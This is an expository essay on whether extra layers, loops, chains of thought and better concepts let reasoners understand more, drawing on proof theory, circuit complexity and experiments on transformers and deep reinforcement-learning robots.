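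Ketland notes in a 2005 paper that the unabbreviated proof fills less than one page. Nearly the same proof also covers f(6, 6) or f(1,000, 1,000), while a person who had somehow completed the first-order derivation would have to extend it by an unimaginable number of steps. The person with the short proof clearly understands more, judged by the tests of explaining and predicting new cases.

No possible gain in speed would let anyone finish the longer proof, so a reasoner who lacks the concept will never get the answer. Because both proofs reach the same conclusion, the speed-only view can still describe the difference as one of time, but in a case like this the distinction between thinking faster and understanding more has no practical meaning.

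The concept matters more here than the order of logic. Boolos's proof is second-order because it refers to all sets of numbers at once, but the same argument works in set theory, whose axioms are first-order and treat sets as objects. The argument fails with only the five premises because they give no way to define N.

People accept the inference easily, which Boolos took as strong evidence that human reasoning doesn't work like a standard first-order system. Ketland's 2005 paper adds everyday examples. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two share a house. Anyone who can compare 100 with 99 sees this immediately, but Ketland estimates that a first-order derivation without numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. He also found that non-mathematicians think it obvious that if 20 people are given 15 handouts, some of them will have to share. So people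 routinely use a higher level of abstraction, usually without noticing, to avoid reasoning they could never carry out in full.

### What it costs to do without lemmas

Lemmas can also make proofs much shorter within first-order logic, without any sets. A lemma is a result that a mathematician proves once and then uses as often as needed. Logicians call the step that brings a lemma into a proof a cut. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed that any proof in first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts. Leitsch's *On proof mining by cut-elimination* describes this procedure as eliminating lemmas. The rewritten proof may reveal concrete information that the lemmas had hidden.

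Rewriting a proof without lemmas can also make it enormously longer. Suppose each of 30 lemmas uses the previous one twice. Without lemmas, the final proof needs about a billion copies of the first argument. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in the late 1970s that the growth can be far worse. Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979) constructs a series of formulas whose proofs grow linearly along the series with lemmas, but faster than any stack of exponentials of fixed height without them. One formula early in the series has a proof of at most 253 lines with lemmas, while resolution, a method that many automated provers use, needs at least 10^19,200 clauses to prove it.

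In *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, Buss (2012) explains how short proofs of this kind work. Suppose that 0 is reachable, and that whenever a number is reachable, the next one is too. The task is to prove that some huge number is reachable, without counting up to it.

A number x is a "jump" if adding 2^x to any reachable number gives another reachable number. Zero is a jump, because 2^0 is 1. If x is a jump, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x + 1) is the same as adding 2^x twice. And if x is a jump, then 2^x is reachable, because we can add 2^x to 0.

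A number x is a "superjump" if adding 2^x to any jump gives another jump. The same short argument shows that 0 is a superjump and that if x is a superjump, so is x + 1. If x is a superjump, 2^x is a jump, so 2 to the power of 2^x is reachable. Each further definition adds another exponential. Starting from 0 at the top level, five levels of definitions are enough to reach 65,536, and six reach 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits.

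A proof without lemmas has to apply the rule that if a number is reachable, so is the next one, separately to every number along the way. If it skipped one, we could suppose that the numbers up to that one were reachable and no later ones were. Everything the proof relied on would still be true, but its conclusion would be false.

This is probably the clearest mathematical example of what levels of abstraction can do, because each concept is defined in terms of the one below and we can calculate what each adds. Buss also proved that the height of the stack of exponentials can nearly match the depth of the lemmas, meaning how deeply they nest logical operations such as "for all" and "if". This is close to the maximum possible increase, since earlier work had shown that removing lemmas never lengthens a proof by much more.

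### Finding the right concept

A short proof may still be hard to find. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of Boolos's problem on automated provers that work in higher-order logic. Even with that logic and a computer's speed, the provers couldn't solve the problem unaided. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of the pairs x and y for which f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. With these, several provers found a short proof, and the researchers were surprised that the programs also discovered the necessary lemmas themselves.

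Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report that a single definition is enough for the provers to finish in milliseconds, but that they generally still don't introduce such definitions on their own. So a reasoner can be fast and have a sufficiently powerful logic, yet still lack one idea it needs. This is a limit of one family of programs, built around methods that avoid cuts, and doesn't show that other AI systems can't invent concepts.

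Gödel wondered whether fast search could make such ideas unnecessary. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, he asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a first-order statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. He considered such slow growth entirely possible. Speed could then replace insight for any question with a reasonably short proof in the chosen system. Buss argued in a 2021 talk that this is unlikely, because discovering mathematical truths seems inherently hard for people and machines, even when they work together. If Buss is right, much depends on having good concepts before the search begins.

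So far people have supplied those concepts. They invented N and the chains of definitions, and they proved the theorems about what happens without them, so none of these results shows that humans lack the higher levels. The results even give some reason to expect that people could learn from a machine that had found a new concept, since readers who would never have thought of N can still read Boolos's proof, which is less than a page long.

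Learning might be harder if the machine's concept were built on many others. In Buss's chain, each definition contains the previous one twice, so the thirtieth, written out in full, would contain about a billion copies of the original idea. A reader can follow it by naming each level and noticing that they all follow the same rule, so anyone who understands two levels can understand thirty. But if every level of a machine's theory required a new idea, that method would not help, and learning all the levels could again take longer than a career.

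## Proofs about what extra layers add to a neural network

In Buss's chain, a few definitions reach enormous numbers because each builds on the one before. Each layer of a neural network also builds on the one before, so extra layers might shorten a calculation as extra definitions shorten a proof. Theorists have proved several results like this, mostly by comparing networks with circuits, a simpler model of computation they have studied for decades.

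### Circuits, size and depth

A circuit consists of simple components called gates, connected by wires that carry 0s and 1s and never loop back. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

Suppose a circuit has to find out whether an odd number of eight switches are on, using gates that output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. It could combine the first two switches, combine the result with the third switch, and so on, through seven gates in a row. Or it could combine the switches in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, then the last two results. Both circuits have the same size (total work) of 7 gates, but the first has a depth (number of serial steps) of 7 and the second has a depth of 3.

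Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs can have any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. The class TC0 contains the problems that a family can solve under these conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Apart from NOT, they can have any number of inputs.
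- One simple program can generate all the circuits in the family.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that TC0, the class of problems these circuits can solve, includes multiplication, division and sorting.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer combines information from different tokens, a process called attention, and then updates a list of numbers for every token. It handles all the tokens at once, which lets developers train large models on many processors.

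*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that one forward pass of a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the basic method behind such proofs, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small fixed-depth circuit and then joins the circuits together. Averaging numbers from many tokens requires majority gates. Because the transformer has the same number of layers for every input, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth.

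The proof assumes that the number of binary digits in each of the transformer's internal values grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough to identify any position in the input. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, could read at most 2,048 tokens, which requires 11 digits. A transformer is weaker if the number of digits stays fixed as inputs get longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that one pass through such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates.

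The theorem is about exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer might still solve a problem outside TC0 for every input short enough to matter in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that rereads its own output, as current models do.

To show that one pass can't solve a particular problem, we also need to know that the problem is outside TC0, and theorists mostly rely on conjectures for this. For example, imagine five cups in a ring and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. If each instruction rotates the whole ring by some number of places, the order of the instructions doesn't matter, so a circuit can add up the moves and take the remainder after dividing by five. If the instructions can be any rearrangements, the order does matter, and nobody knows a similar shortcut.

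David Barrington proved in 1986 that this general cup problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1. NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe NC1 is larger than TC0. If it is, no fixed-depth transformer can follow the cups through lists of every length in a single pass.

Other conclusions depend on whether TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If TC0 is smaller, one pass can't always work out the output of a circuit described in the input. But Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved that TC0 and P are different. If they were the same, fixed-depth circuits of manageable size could solve every problem in P, and there would be much less theoretical reason to add layers.

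Some weaker limits are certain. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits can't always tell whether a long string has more 1s than 0s, so a transformer that computes with a fixed number of digits can't always tell in one pass either.

### What a few more layers add

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out how many layers are enough for problems like the cups. Any two rearrangements in a row have the same effect as some single rearrangement. A network can therefore combine 1,024 rearrangements in pairs to get 512, combine those to get 256, and have the answer after ten rounds. For a list of length n, this method needs 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. That is 45 layers for 1,024 rearrangements, and four more each time the list doubles. A network with 32 layers can therefore handle a list of 64, and one with 80 layers can handle about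 260,000.

A similar method can tell whether a route exists between two junctions on a map of one-way roads. The network finds all the routes that use one road, joins them into routes of up to two roads, then four, and so on. For 1,000 junctions this takes only 38 layers, but the construction gives the network a billion blank tokens as working space.

Widening the layers helps much less. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input's length.

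They also trained transformers on lists of rearrangements of five objects, using 100 million examples, and recorded how far into a list each model stayed at least 95% accurate. On the curves they fitted to the best training runs, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 could follow about 23 rearrangements. Doubling its width raised this to about 30, while increasing its depth to 24 layers raised it to about 310. Each doubling of the list's length required 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the theory. This is good evidence that training can find such solutions, at least on one artificial task.

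Depth that grows this slowly probably isn't enough for every problem. Theorists believe that some problems in P can't be solved much faster by doing steps in parallel, and the repeated squaring described earlier may be one of them. A transformer would need many more layers to solve long versions of such problems in one pass.

### A sawtooth that needs depth

The advantage of depth over width for the cup problem depends on a conjecture, but a result by Matus Telgarsky about simpler networks does not. Each node in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a single input x, the graph of one node's output is a line with one bend.

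The construction in Telgarsky (2015), *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, uses a function that folds the line from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its original length:

- f(x) = 2x, if x is at most 1/2.
- f(x) = 2(1 − x), if x is more than 1/2.

The graph of f rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tooth of a saw. Applying f to its own output gives two teeth, a third application gives four, and k applications give 2^(k − 1). Each application takes two layers of at most two nodes each.

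Adding nodes to an existing layer does much less than adding layers. If one function's graph has *a* straight pieces and another's has *b*, their sum has at most about *a* + *b* pieces, but feeding one function into the other can produce *a* × *b*. So a network with *l* layers of *m* nodes has at most (2*m*)^*l* pieces. A network with far fewer pieces than a sawtooth graph can't follow most of the teeth.

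For example, with 43 folds, there are 2^43 evenly spaced points that alternate between the bottoms and tops of the teeth. A network with 86 layers of two nodes each can correctly classify every point as a top or a bottom. By Telgarsky's bound, any network with two layers of 524,288 nodes each gets at least a sixth of the points wrong.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to many other kinds of network. For example, there is a network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 nodes that no network of the kind described above with at most 20 layers and about a million nodes can approximate well. Even one extra layer can make a large difference. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) presents a function that a small three-layer network can compute but a two-layer network can't approximate well unless its width grows exponentially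 with the number of inputs.

George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a shallow network can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. Shallow networks can therefore approximate all of these functions in principle, but in practice the width required can exceed anything people could build.

The size of the gap also depends on whether we measure a network by its number of nodes or by the size of its weights. Every fold doubles the slope, so after 43 folds the sides of the teeth have a slope of nearly nine trillion. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) used the size of the weights. They proved that if the weights are limited so that such steepness can't build up from layer to layer, extra depth adds almost nothing for functions of one variable. They argue that the number of nodes may be of little use in predicting which functions a network is likely to learn.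 If so, Telgarsky's theorem may be better evidence of what deep networks could compute than of what they gain in practice.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought gives a model another way to perform more serial steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. To find the next symbol the machine reads, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position on the tape, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

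What the transformer can do depends on how the chain's length grows with the length of the input, n. The table combines their results with later ones:

| Length of the chain | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | The cup problem, and any other that requires keeping track of a fixed number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
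| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

Most of these proofs use a simplified form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof of the result in the last row for the form that real models use.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits, showing that a chain of T tokens is enough to compute any circuit with T gates. The chain's length depends on the number of gates, not the circuit's depth. A circuit with a million gates and a depth of 20 would take a million tokens by this method, though a parallel machine could run it in 20 steps. So a chain of thought can replace extra layers, but it may need far more tokens than the number of layers it replaces.

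Transformers can solve more problems with longer chains of thought, no matter how long the chains already are. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for inputs of length n, transformers with chains of about n^2.1 tokens can solve problems that no transformer can solve with chains of about n². The same is true for any similar increase, provided that the shorter chain is at least as long as the input. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, because it builds on a 1965 theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Translating directly between transformers and Turing machines would only have separated chains of length n from chains of length n^9. The researchers closed most of this gap by padding the inputs with meaningless symbols.

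These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary training can find them for problems like the cups in a transformer with only one layer. After training on short lists, their model could handle longer ones only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Each round of training on its own longer chains then doubled the length it could handle.

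Real models also make mistakes. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) analysed a chain of thought as a series of choices and found that extra steps reduce the error only up to a certain length.

### People with paper

People can write down intermediate steps too. Someone with a list of 1,024 rearrangements can note the new order of the cups after each one, which takes just under three hours at ten seconds a line. The 45-layer transformer gives the same answer in one pass. A person without notes would probably fail, but a person with notes differs from the transformer only in speed.

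The same is true of any function that extra layers let a network compute in one pass. If a network has twice as many layers of the same width, the clerk from the pencil-and-paper argument needs about twice as long for each token. Extra layers can therefore make a function impractical for people to compute, but not impossible in principle.

Of the four tests of understanding, extra depth seems most relevant to seeing at once, since a deeper network can answer directly where a shallower one has to write out steps. But in the cup problem, the deeper network still derives the answer, combining the rearrangements in ten rounds without writing anything down.

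Each of those ten rounds does the same thing to a shorter list, so they shouldn't be counted as ten levels of abstraction. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a version that runs one block of eight layers repeatedly. Telgarsky's sawtooth needs only three distinct nodes if the network can reuse them in a loop. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that his later construction uses few distinct parameters. The network with 16,008 layers has five.

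The sawtooth also shows that a deep computation can have a simple result. If we number its points from left to right, starting at 0, the even-numbered points are at the bottom of the teeth and the odd-numbered ones are at the top. The 86 layers therefore work out whether a number is odd or even, which a child can tell from the last digit of the written number.

A better concept can also make extra layers unnecessary. If someone notices that the cups only move around a ring, they can replace the ten rounds with one sum and a remainder. The theorems show how many layers or written steps are enough for a given method, and sometimes that no method could work with fewer, but they don't show whether a network with more layers is more likely to learn this shortcut.

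## Experiments that change how deeply a network computes

The theorems about layers and chains of thought describe what some network could compute, which may differ from what a trained network does compute. Researchers can study trained networks by changing the number of layers, running the same layers several times or deleting a model's written steps.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the first and last of these methods to test whether the text in a chain of thought helps a model reach its answer or merely accompanies an answer it would have given anyway. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size (those in TC0) can reach on it. One forward pass of a transformer is such a circuit, and a fixed number of passes is a somewhat deeper circuit whose depth is still fixed. The ceiling therefore limits every transformer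 that answers without a chain, regardless of its training. A single pass could be enough for a task whose ceiling is 1, but if the ceiling equals the accuracy of guessing, a model without a chain can do no better than guess on sufficiently long inputs.

They also proved that a transformer can't exceed the ceiling if someone replaces its finished chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain, such as a row of filler tokens. The model has already performed its serial steps, but the results were in the deleted text, so it has to answer from one pass over the question and the filler.

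### Multiplying rearrangements of five cups

The main task is a version of the cup problem that uses only rearrangements an even number of swaps can produce. These 60 rearrangements form a group called A5. To multiply two elements, you do one rearrangement after the other. The model reads a list of elements and has to name their product. A random guess is right one time in 60, or about 1.7% of the time.

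Leaving out the odd rearrangements removes a partial shortcut. With all 120, one pass can count the odd ones to tell whether the product is odd or even, which eliminates half the possible answers. In A5 every product is even, so the ceiling is the accuracy of guessing, provided that NC1 is larger than TC0. The ceiling also depends on how often each list comes up. If almost every list had at most three elements that moved any cups, a circuit could pick out those elements and multiply them, and the ceiling would be close to 1.

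He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. Some learned to write the running product after each element before answering, while others had to answer in one pass. During training, the one-pass models received the correct running product at every position in the list, which is much more guidance than the final answer alone. The researchers then measured how far into a list each one-pass model stayed at least 90% accurate:

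| Layers | Elements tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Each doubling of the layers let the model track nearly four times as many elements, and giving it longer lists didn't increase that number. With a chain, a four-layer model was right every time on lists of up to 128 elements. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced its accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance.

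These results fit the theory well and show that written steps can more than make up for missing layers. But the models that wrote out steps used the most obvious method, multiplying one element at a time. The extra serial steps let them apply it to longer lists.

The researchers also trained four-layer models to write only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on, and all of these models stayed at chance. A network that can track 30 elements in one pass has enough layers to multiply two elements into the product at a time, so training must have failed to find a method that the network could have used.

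### When a shortcut exists

The researchers also used two other groups with 60 elements whose ceiling is 1. In the first, multiplying elements means adding numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 60. Four-layer models answered correctly in one pass on lists of 128 elements, more than four times the length that similar models could handle for A5. They had apparently found a way to add up the whole list at once, which a person would describe as noticing that the order doesn't matter.

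The models learned only part of the second group's shortcut, which is more complicated. They could narrow the answer to four possibilities and then guessed, so they were right a quarter of the time. They needed the extra guidance to learn even the first shortcut. Models trained only on final answers stayed at chance on lists of just eight.

Some trained networks can therefore replace a series of steps with a better method, which is closer to a gain in understanding than tracking more cups is. However, the networks in these comparisons had four layers, so the results don't show whether deeper networks would find such shortcuts more often.

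Larger models did not find the shortcut. He and colleagues gave the same tasks in words to Qwen3, a family of language models with publicly available weights. An object starts in one of 60 orientations, such as "Upright-North", and the prompt lists the rotations to apply and where each one leads. Writing at most 2,048 tokens, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was right on A5 62% of the time with four rotations, 29% with eight and 4% with sixteen. With filler in place of a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right.

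The researchers expected filler to do almost no harm when the rotations amounted to addition, because one pass could in principle solve that version. But the models' accuracy fell to chance there too. They had been working through the table one rotation at a time instead of using the fact that it described addition. The names were arbitrary, so a person might also need a while to see the pattern.

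### Erasing the reasoning on mathematics problems

This result affects how we should read a test by He and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. They tested four models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, all small by the standards of 2026. Answering in one pass, without their chains, the models solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. Erasing the chain lowered each model's score by 52 to 60 percentage points. Larger models solved more problems in one pass, but they also solved more overall, so the share that depended on the chain didn't shrink.

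Nobody knows how many MATH-500 problems a model could solve in one pass, since some may have shortcuts that a different model could use. Qwen3 depended entirely on its chain of thought even for a task that one pass could solve, so the 52 to 60 points measure how much these models relied on writing out their reasoning.

The final answer seems to come fairly directly from the text. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the researchers kept only the first half of the 32-billion-parameter model's chain and forced the model to answer. It got 33% right, and the correct answer appeared in the first half for 38% of the problems. So the model usually couldn't finish the remaining work without writing it out. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain made little difference, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that gave the answer.

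Writing out steps can also make a model less accurate if it can't carry them out reliably. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic were true, then tested them on statements with longer proofs than those in training. Some models wrote a proof before answering and others answered directly. Writing a proof generally helped the larger models on varied statements with fairly short proofs. On a narrow set of problems with very long proofs, the models that answered directly did better by up to 50 percentage points, partly because the proof-writing models often failed to finish their proofs.

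Those problems were versions of the pigeonhole principle, which the earlier example of 100 people in 99 houses illustrates. Propositional logic has no numbers, so a proof can be exponentially long, while someone who can count often only needs to compare two numbers. The direct models may have learned something like counting, which would be a better concept than the one in the written proofs, or they may have used some cruder pattern in the statements. We can't tell which from their true-or-false answers alone.

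### Running the same layers again

A network can also perform more serial steps by passing its results through the same layers several times. This adds almost no parameters, so it helps separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more stored information.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, compared the two in language models with 16 and 20 layers. Their models pass the final layer's result for one token into the computation for the next. The researchers added "thought steps", in which the model runs through its layers again before predicting the next token but writes nothing. They scored the models in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better:

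| Model | Starting with 16 layers | Starting with 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| Two thought steps | 0.776 | 0.736 |
| Three times as many layers | 0.771 | 0.731 |

For the smaller model, tripling the layers improved the score by 0.027, and two thought steps improved it by 0.022, or 81.5% as much. For the larger model, the same ratio was 83.9%. The models with thought steps saved memory because they had about 65% fewer parameters than the deeper ones, but they took about as long to produce each token.

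This suggests that most of the benefit of the extra layers came from having more steps. The evidence is imperfect, because each layer contained several alternative sub-networks and could use different ones each time it ran. Separate layers also kept some advantage. The gap between one thought step and twice as many layers grew from 0.003 to 0.006 as the training data increased eightfold. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, so the study doesn't show whether extra steps can also replace extra layers for reasoning.

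*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested looped layers on reasoning more directly. The model can run its 24 layers up to eight times before choosing among given answers, and it writes no text. In one task, each person in a chain says that another person lies or tells the truth, and the model has to decide whether the last person tells the truth. For example, if Omar is known to be honest, Bert says Omar tells the truth, and Ben says Bert lies, then Ben is lying. The researchers trained the model on chains of up to eight statements and tested it on up to sixteen, with irrelevant statements mixed in.

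A model counted as handling a given length if it was at least 75% accurate at that length and every shorter one. By this standard, SanSi handled chains of length 3 after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. On chains longer than any in training, it was right 72.6% of the time after eight loops. A model with three times as many parameters and a single pass scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Training the larger model for four times as long improved its accuracy on the training lengths, but it still scored 51.5% on longer chains.

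Once you have picked out the relevant statements, you can solve these puzzles more quickly by counting the accusations of lying. If the first person is honest, the last one lies exactly when the count is odd. A model that fully used this rule would need no extra loops for longer chains, except perhaps to find the relevant statements. SanSi's dependence on loops suggests that it mostly followed the chain from person to person.

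On a broad test of 10,027 decisions, SanSi scored 72.0% after eight loops, compared with 58.4% for a model of the same shape that ran its layers once. Looping added only 3.1 percentage points on simple classification but 15.1 on problems with several steps. The larger single-pass model still did slightly better overall, partly because it knew more. Looping helps a model use what it has learned but can't supply facts it never learned. For example, SanSi answered one science question wrong after every loop, each time with at least 96% confidence, while the larger model answered it correctly.

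Running SanSi for sixteen loops, twice as many as in training, reduced its accuracy to 70.1%. Huang and Gan's teams both found that a model must be trained with extra steps before they help, so we can't assume that a network would keep improving if we ran it for longer.

### Why accuracy can jump suddenly

In some experiments, a network fails completely until it has enough steps, then succeeds almost every time. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) reports this effect in a small transformer that repeats a single block of layers. The network receives a map of one-way connections and must determine whether there is a route between two points. Chen trained it on routes with up to five connections and tested it on longer ones.

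The network solved routes of up to eight connections almost perfectly when it had at least as many steps as the route had connections. With one step fewer, its accuracy fell to chance. Chen let each point exchange information only with its neighbours, so information about the starting point could travel just one connection per step. The network used the same method throughout, and it succeeded once it had enough steps for the information to arrive.

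The change was gradual on two other tasks, where the network could look at any part of the input in every step. On family-relationship puzzles, for example, accuracy on chains of five relationships rose from 69.8% with one step to 81.7% with twelve. On the map task, the first network couldn't handle routes with ten connections however long it ran, but a wider network solved 84% of them, so the number of steps wasn't the only limit.

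Chen also found that training can make a network less likely to use its extra steps. He trained some networks to give a correct answer after every step. On routes with twelve connections, these networks reached 65 to 69% accuracy after one step, before the necessary information could have arrived. They were probably using clues such as the number of connections in the map. On routes with ten connections, they never rose above chance, even with plenty of steps.

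### Thousand-layer networks and new behaviour

The most striking jumps come from simulated robots. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Their robots explored without demonstrations or rewards and learned which actions tended to lead to which later situations. Networks for this usually have two to five layers, but the researchers used up to 1,024. They scored each robot by how many of 1,000 time steps it spent near its goal.

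Networks with up to 64 layers scored two to five times as high as four-layer networks at moving objects with an arm, more than 20 times as high in some long mazes, and more than 50 times as high on some tasks with a humanoid robot. Scores often jumped at a particular depth, which was 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another.

The humanoid's behaviour changed as well:

- With 4 layers, it fell over or threw itself towards the goal.
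- With 16 layers, it walked upright to the goal.
- In a maze with a wall in the way, a robot with 64 layers struggled and collapsed.
- With 256 layers, some robots vaulted over the wall, and others sat on it and wriggled across.

In three environments, going from 4 to 8 layers improved performance more than making each of the 4 layers eight times as wide. This is consistent with Telgarsky's results, though the researchers didn't test whether the networks used anything like his construction.

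Nobody programmed the robot to vault, and the shallower networks never learned to do it, so it is fair to call vaulting a new ability. It is harder to say whether the network had a new concept, such as leverage, because the researchers studied its behaviour and not how it represented the wall. A small improvement in balance could also produce a large jump in the score, since a robot that almost gets over the wall ends up on the same side as one that falls over immediately. Giving the robot a wall of a different height, or another obstacle it could use in the same way, would test whether it could transfer what it had learned.

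### What language models do with their layers

Language models seem to use extra depth differently. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* mostly studied Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, on ten school-level mathematics problems. It skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much this changed what later layers computed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed their computation a good deal. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers and almost none on the computation for later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top.

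The second half was still useful for choosing the current token. When the researchers turned the intermediate results into predictions, the model's leading candidates began to resemble its final ones about halfway through. The later layers mainly adjusted the probabilities.

If the model solved problems by building each result on the last within a pass, it should use later layers for problems with more steps. The researchers found no sign of this on harder mathematics problems or on questions that required combining more facts. In one arithmetic problem, a smaller Llama model used the numbers for the last step at about the same layers as those for the first, so it didn't appear to finish the first step before starting the next.

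Deeper models seem to spread the same work over more layers, though the evidence comes mainly from two Qwen models of different depths. Researchers trained linear formulas to predict the output of each layer in the deeper model from the output of each layer in the shallower one. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative position, such as the middle layers of both models. If the deeper model had used its extra layers for new work, its last layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the shallower model.

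This is decent evidence about how these models work, but it comes from only ten problems, and failing to find composition doesn't prove there was none. A linear formula could also miss a new concept that takes up only a small part of a layer's results. The researchers did find signs of mechanisms that involve several layers, and across 132 models, deeper ones still had an advantage after allowing for other differences in scale.

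The findings about robots and language models can both be true. Wang and colleagues started with four layers, which may be too few to control a humanoid, while the language models already had dozens. A robot's network also has to choose each movement in one pass. A language model can write down an intermediate result and use it to produce the next token, so training may put less pressure on it to fit several steps into one pass. The small transformers in the study by He and colleagues used extra layers to track longer lists when training rewarded them for doing so. Language models might do the same with different training.

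### Longer chains and higher concepts

The most useful comparison for the question of understanding is between two groups on which He and colleagues' four-layer models performed very differently. The models handled all 128 elements on the group that amounts to addition, but on A5 they failed after about 30, as we would expect if every further element took more work. A system that has found a better concept should perform as the models did on addition, because its success depends less on the length of the problem. We would still want to know whether it could use the idea elsewhere, for example on a clock with 24 hours instead of a ring with 60 places.

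Most of the other results concern how many steps a network can perform. More layers, more loops and longer chains all help it follow a known procedure further, and sometimes this produces behaviour that shallower networks never show. None of the studies measured how many concepts a network had built on top of one another.

The studies also didn't compare the networks with people. Anyone who has used a clock is familiar with the addition shortcut, a person who takes notes could multiply 128 elements of A5, and people can vault over walls. Researchers chose tasks whose answers they could check, usually because they already had a method for solving them. Such tasks make it easy to see when depth helps, but they leave little chance of finding a concept that people lack.

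## How scaling makes expensive reasoning cheap

A model that multiplies 128 rearrangements by writing out every product has to start again with the next list. People try to avoid repeating work like this. In 1624 the mathematician Henry Briggs published a table of 30,000 logarithms that had taken him years to calculate. Anyone with a copy could replace a long multiplication with an addition and a few look-ups.

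Training can do something similar for a neural network. Amortisation means doing the reasoning once, in training, so that similar problems later take little or no step-by-step work. If developers spend $1 million on training that saves a $10 chain of thought on each question, they recover the cost after 100,000 questions. Unlike Briggs's table, a network can also answer questions nobody worked out in advance, if it has learned something general.

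Reasoning can become cheaper in three ways:

- **Cheaper computing.** Better chips and engineering lower the cost of each token, but the model still writes the same chain of thought.
- **Larger models.** A larger network may answer in one pass what a smaller one had to work out in writing.
- **Training on reasoning.** Developers use long chains of thought as training data, so that a later model reaches the same results in fewer steps or immediately.

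Cheaper computing doesn't change the reasoning, so it can only make it faster or cheaper. The other two might involve better concepts.

### One round of training on reasoning

Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 7^2026, a number with 1,713 digits. The last digits of the powers of 7 go 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat. Only the remainder after dividing 2026 by 4 matters. It is 2, so the answer is 9. One round of training could go like this:

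1. A model writes 64 chains of thought about the problem. Most try to multiply the number out and go wrong, but a few notice the cycle after several thousand tokens.
2. A program keeps the chains that end in 9.
3. Another program cuts the dead ends from these chains, leaving perhaps 200 tokens in each.
4. Training adjusts the next model's parameters to make it more likely to write the short chain when it sees the problem. It does the same for thousands of other problems.
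5. The developers give the new model a problem it hasn't seen, such as the last digit of 3^1001, and it looks for the cycle straight away. They can then train it to answer such questions without writing anything.
6. They choose harder problems, in which finding a last digit is only one step, and repeat the process.

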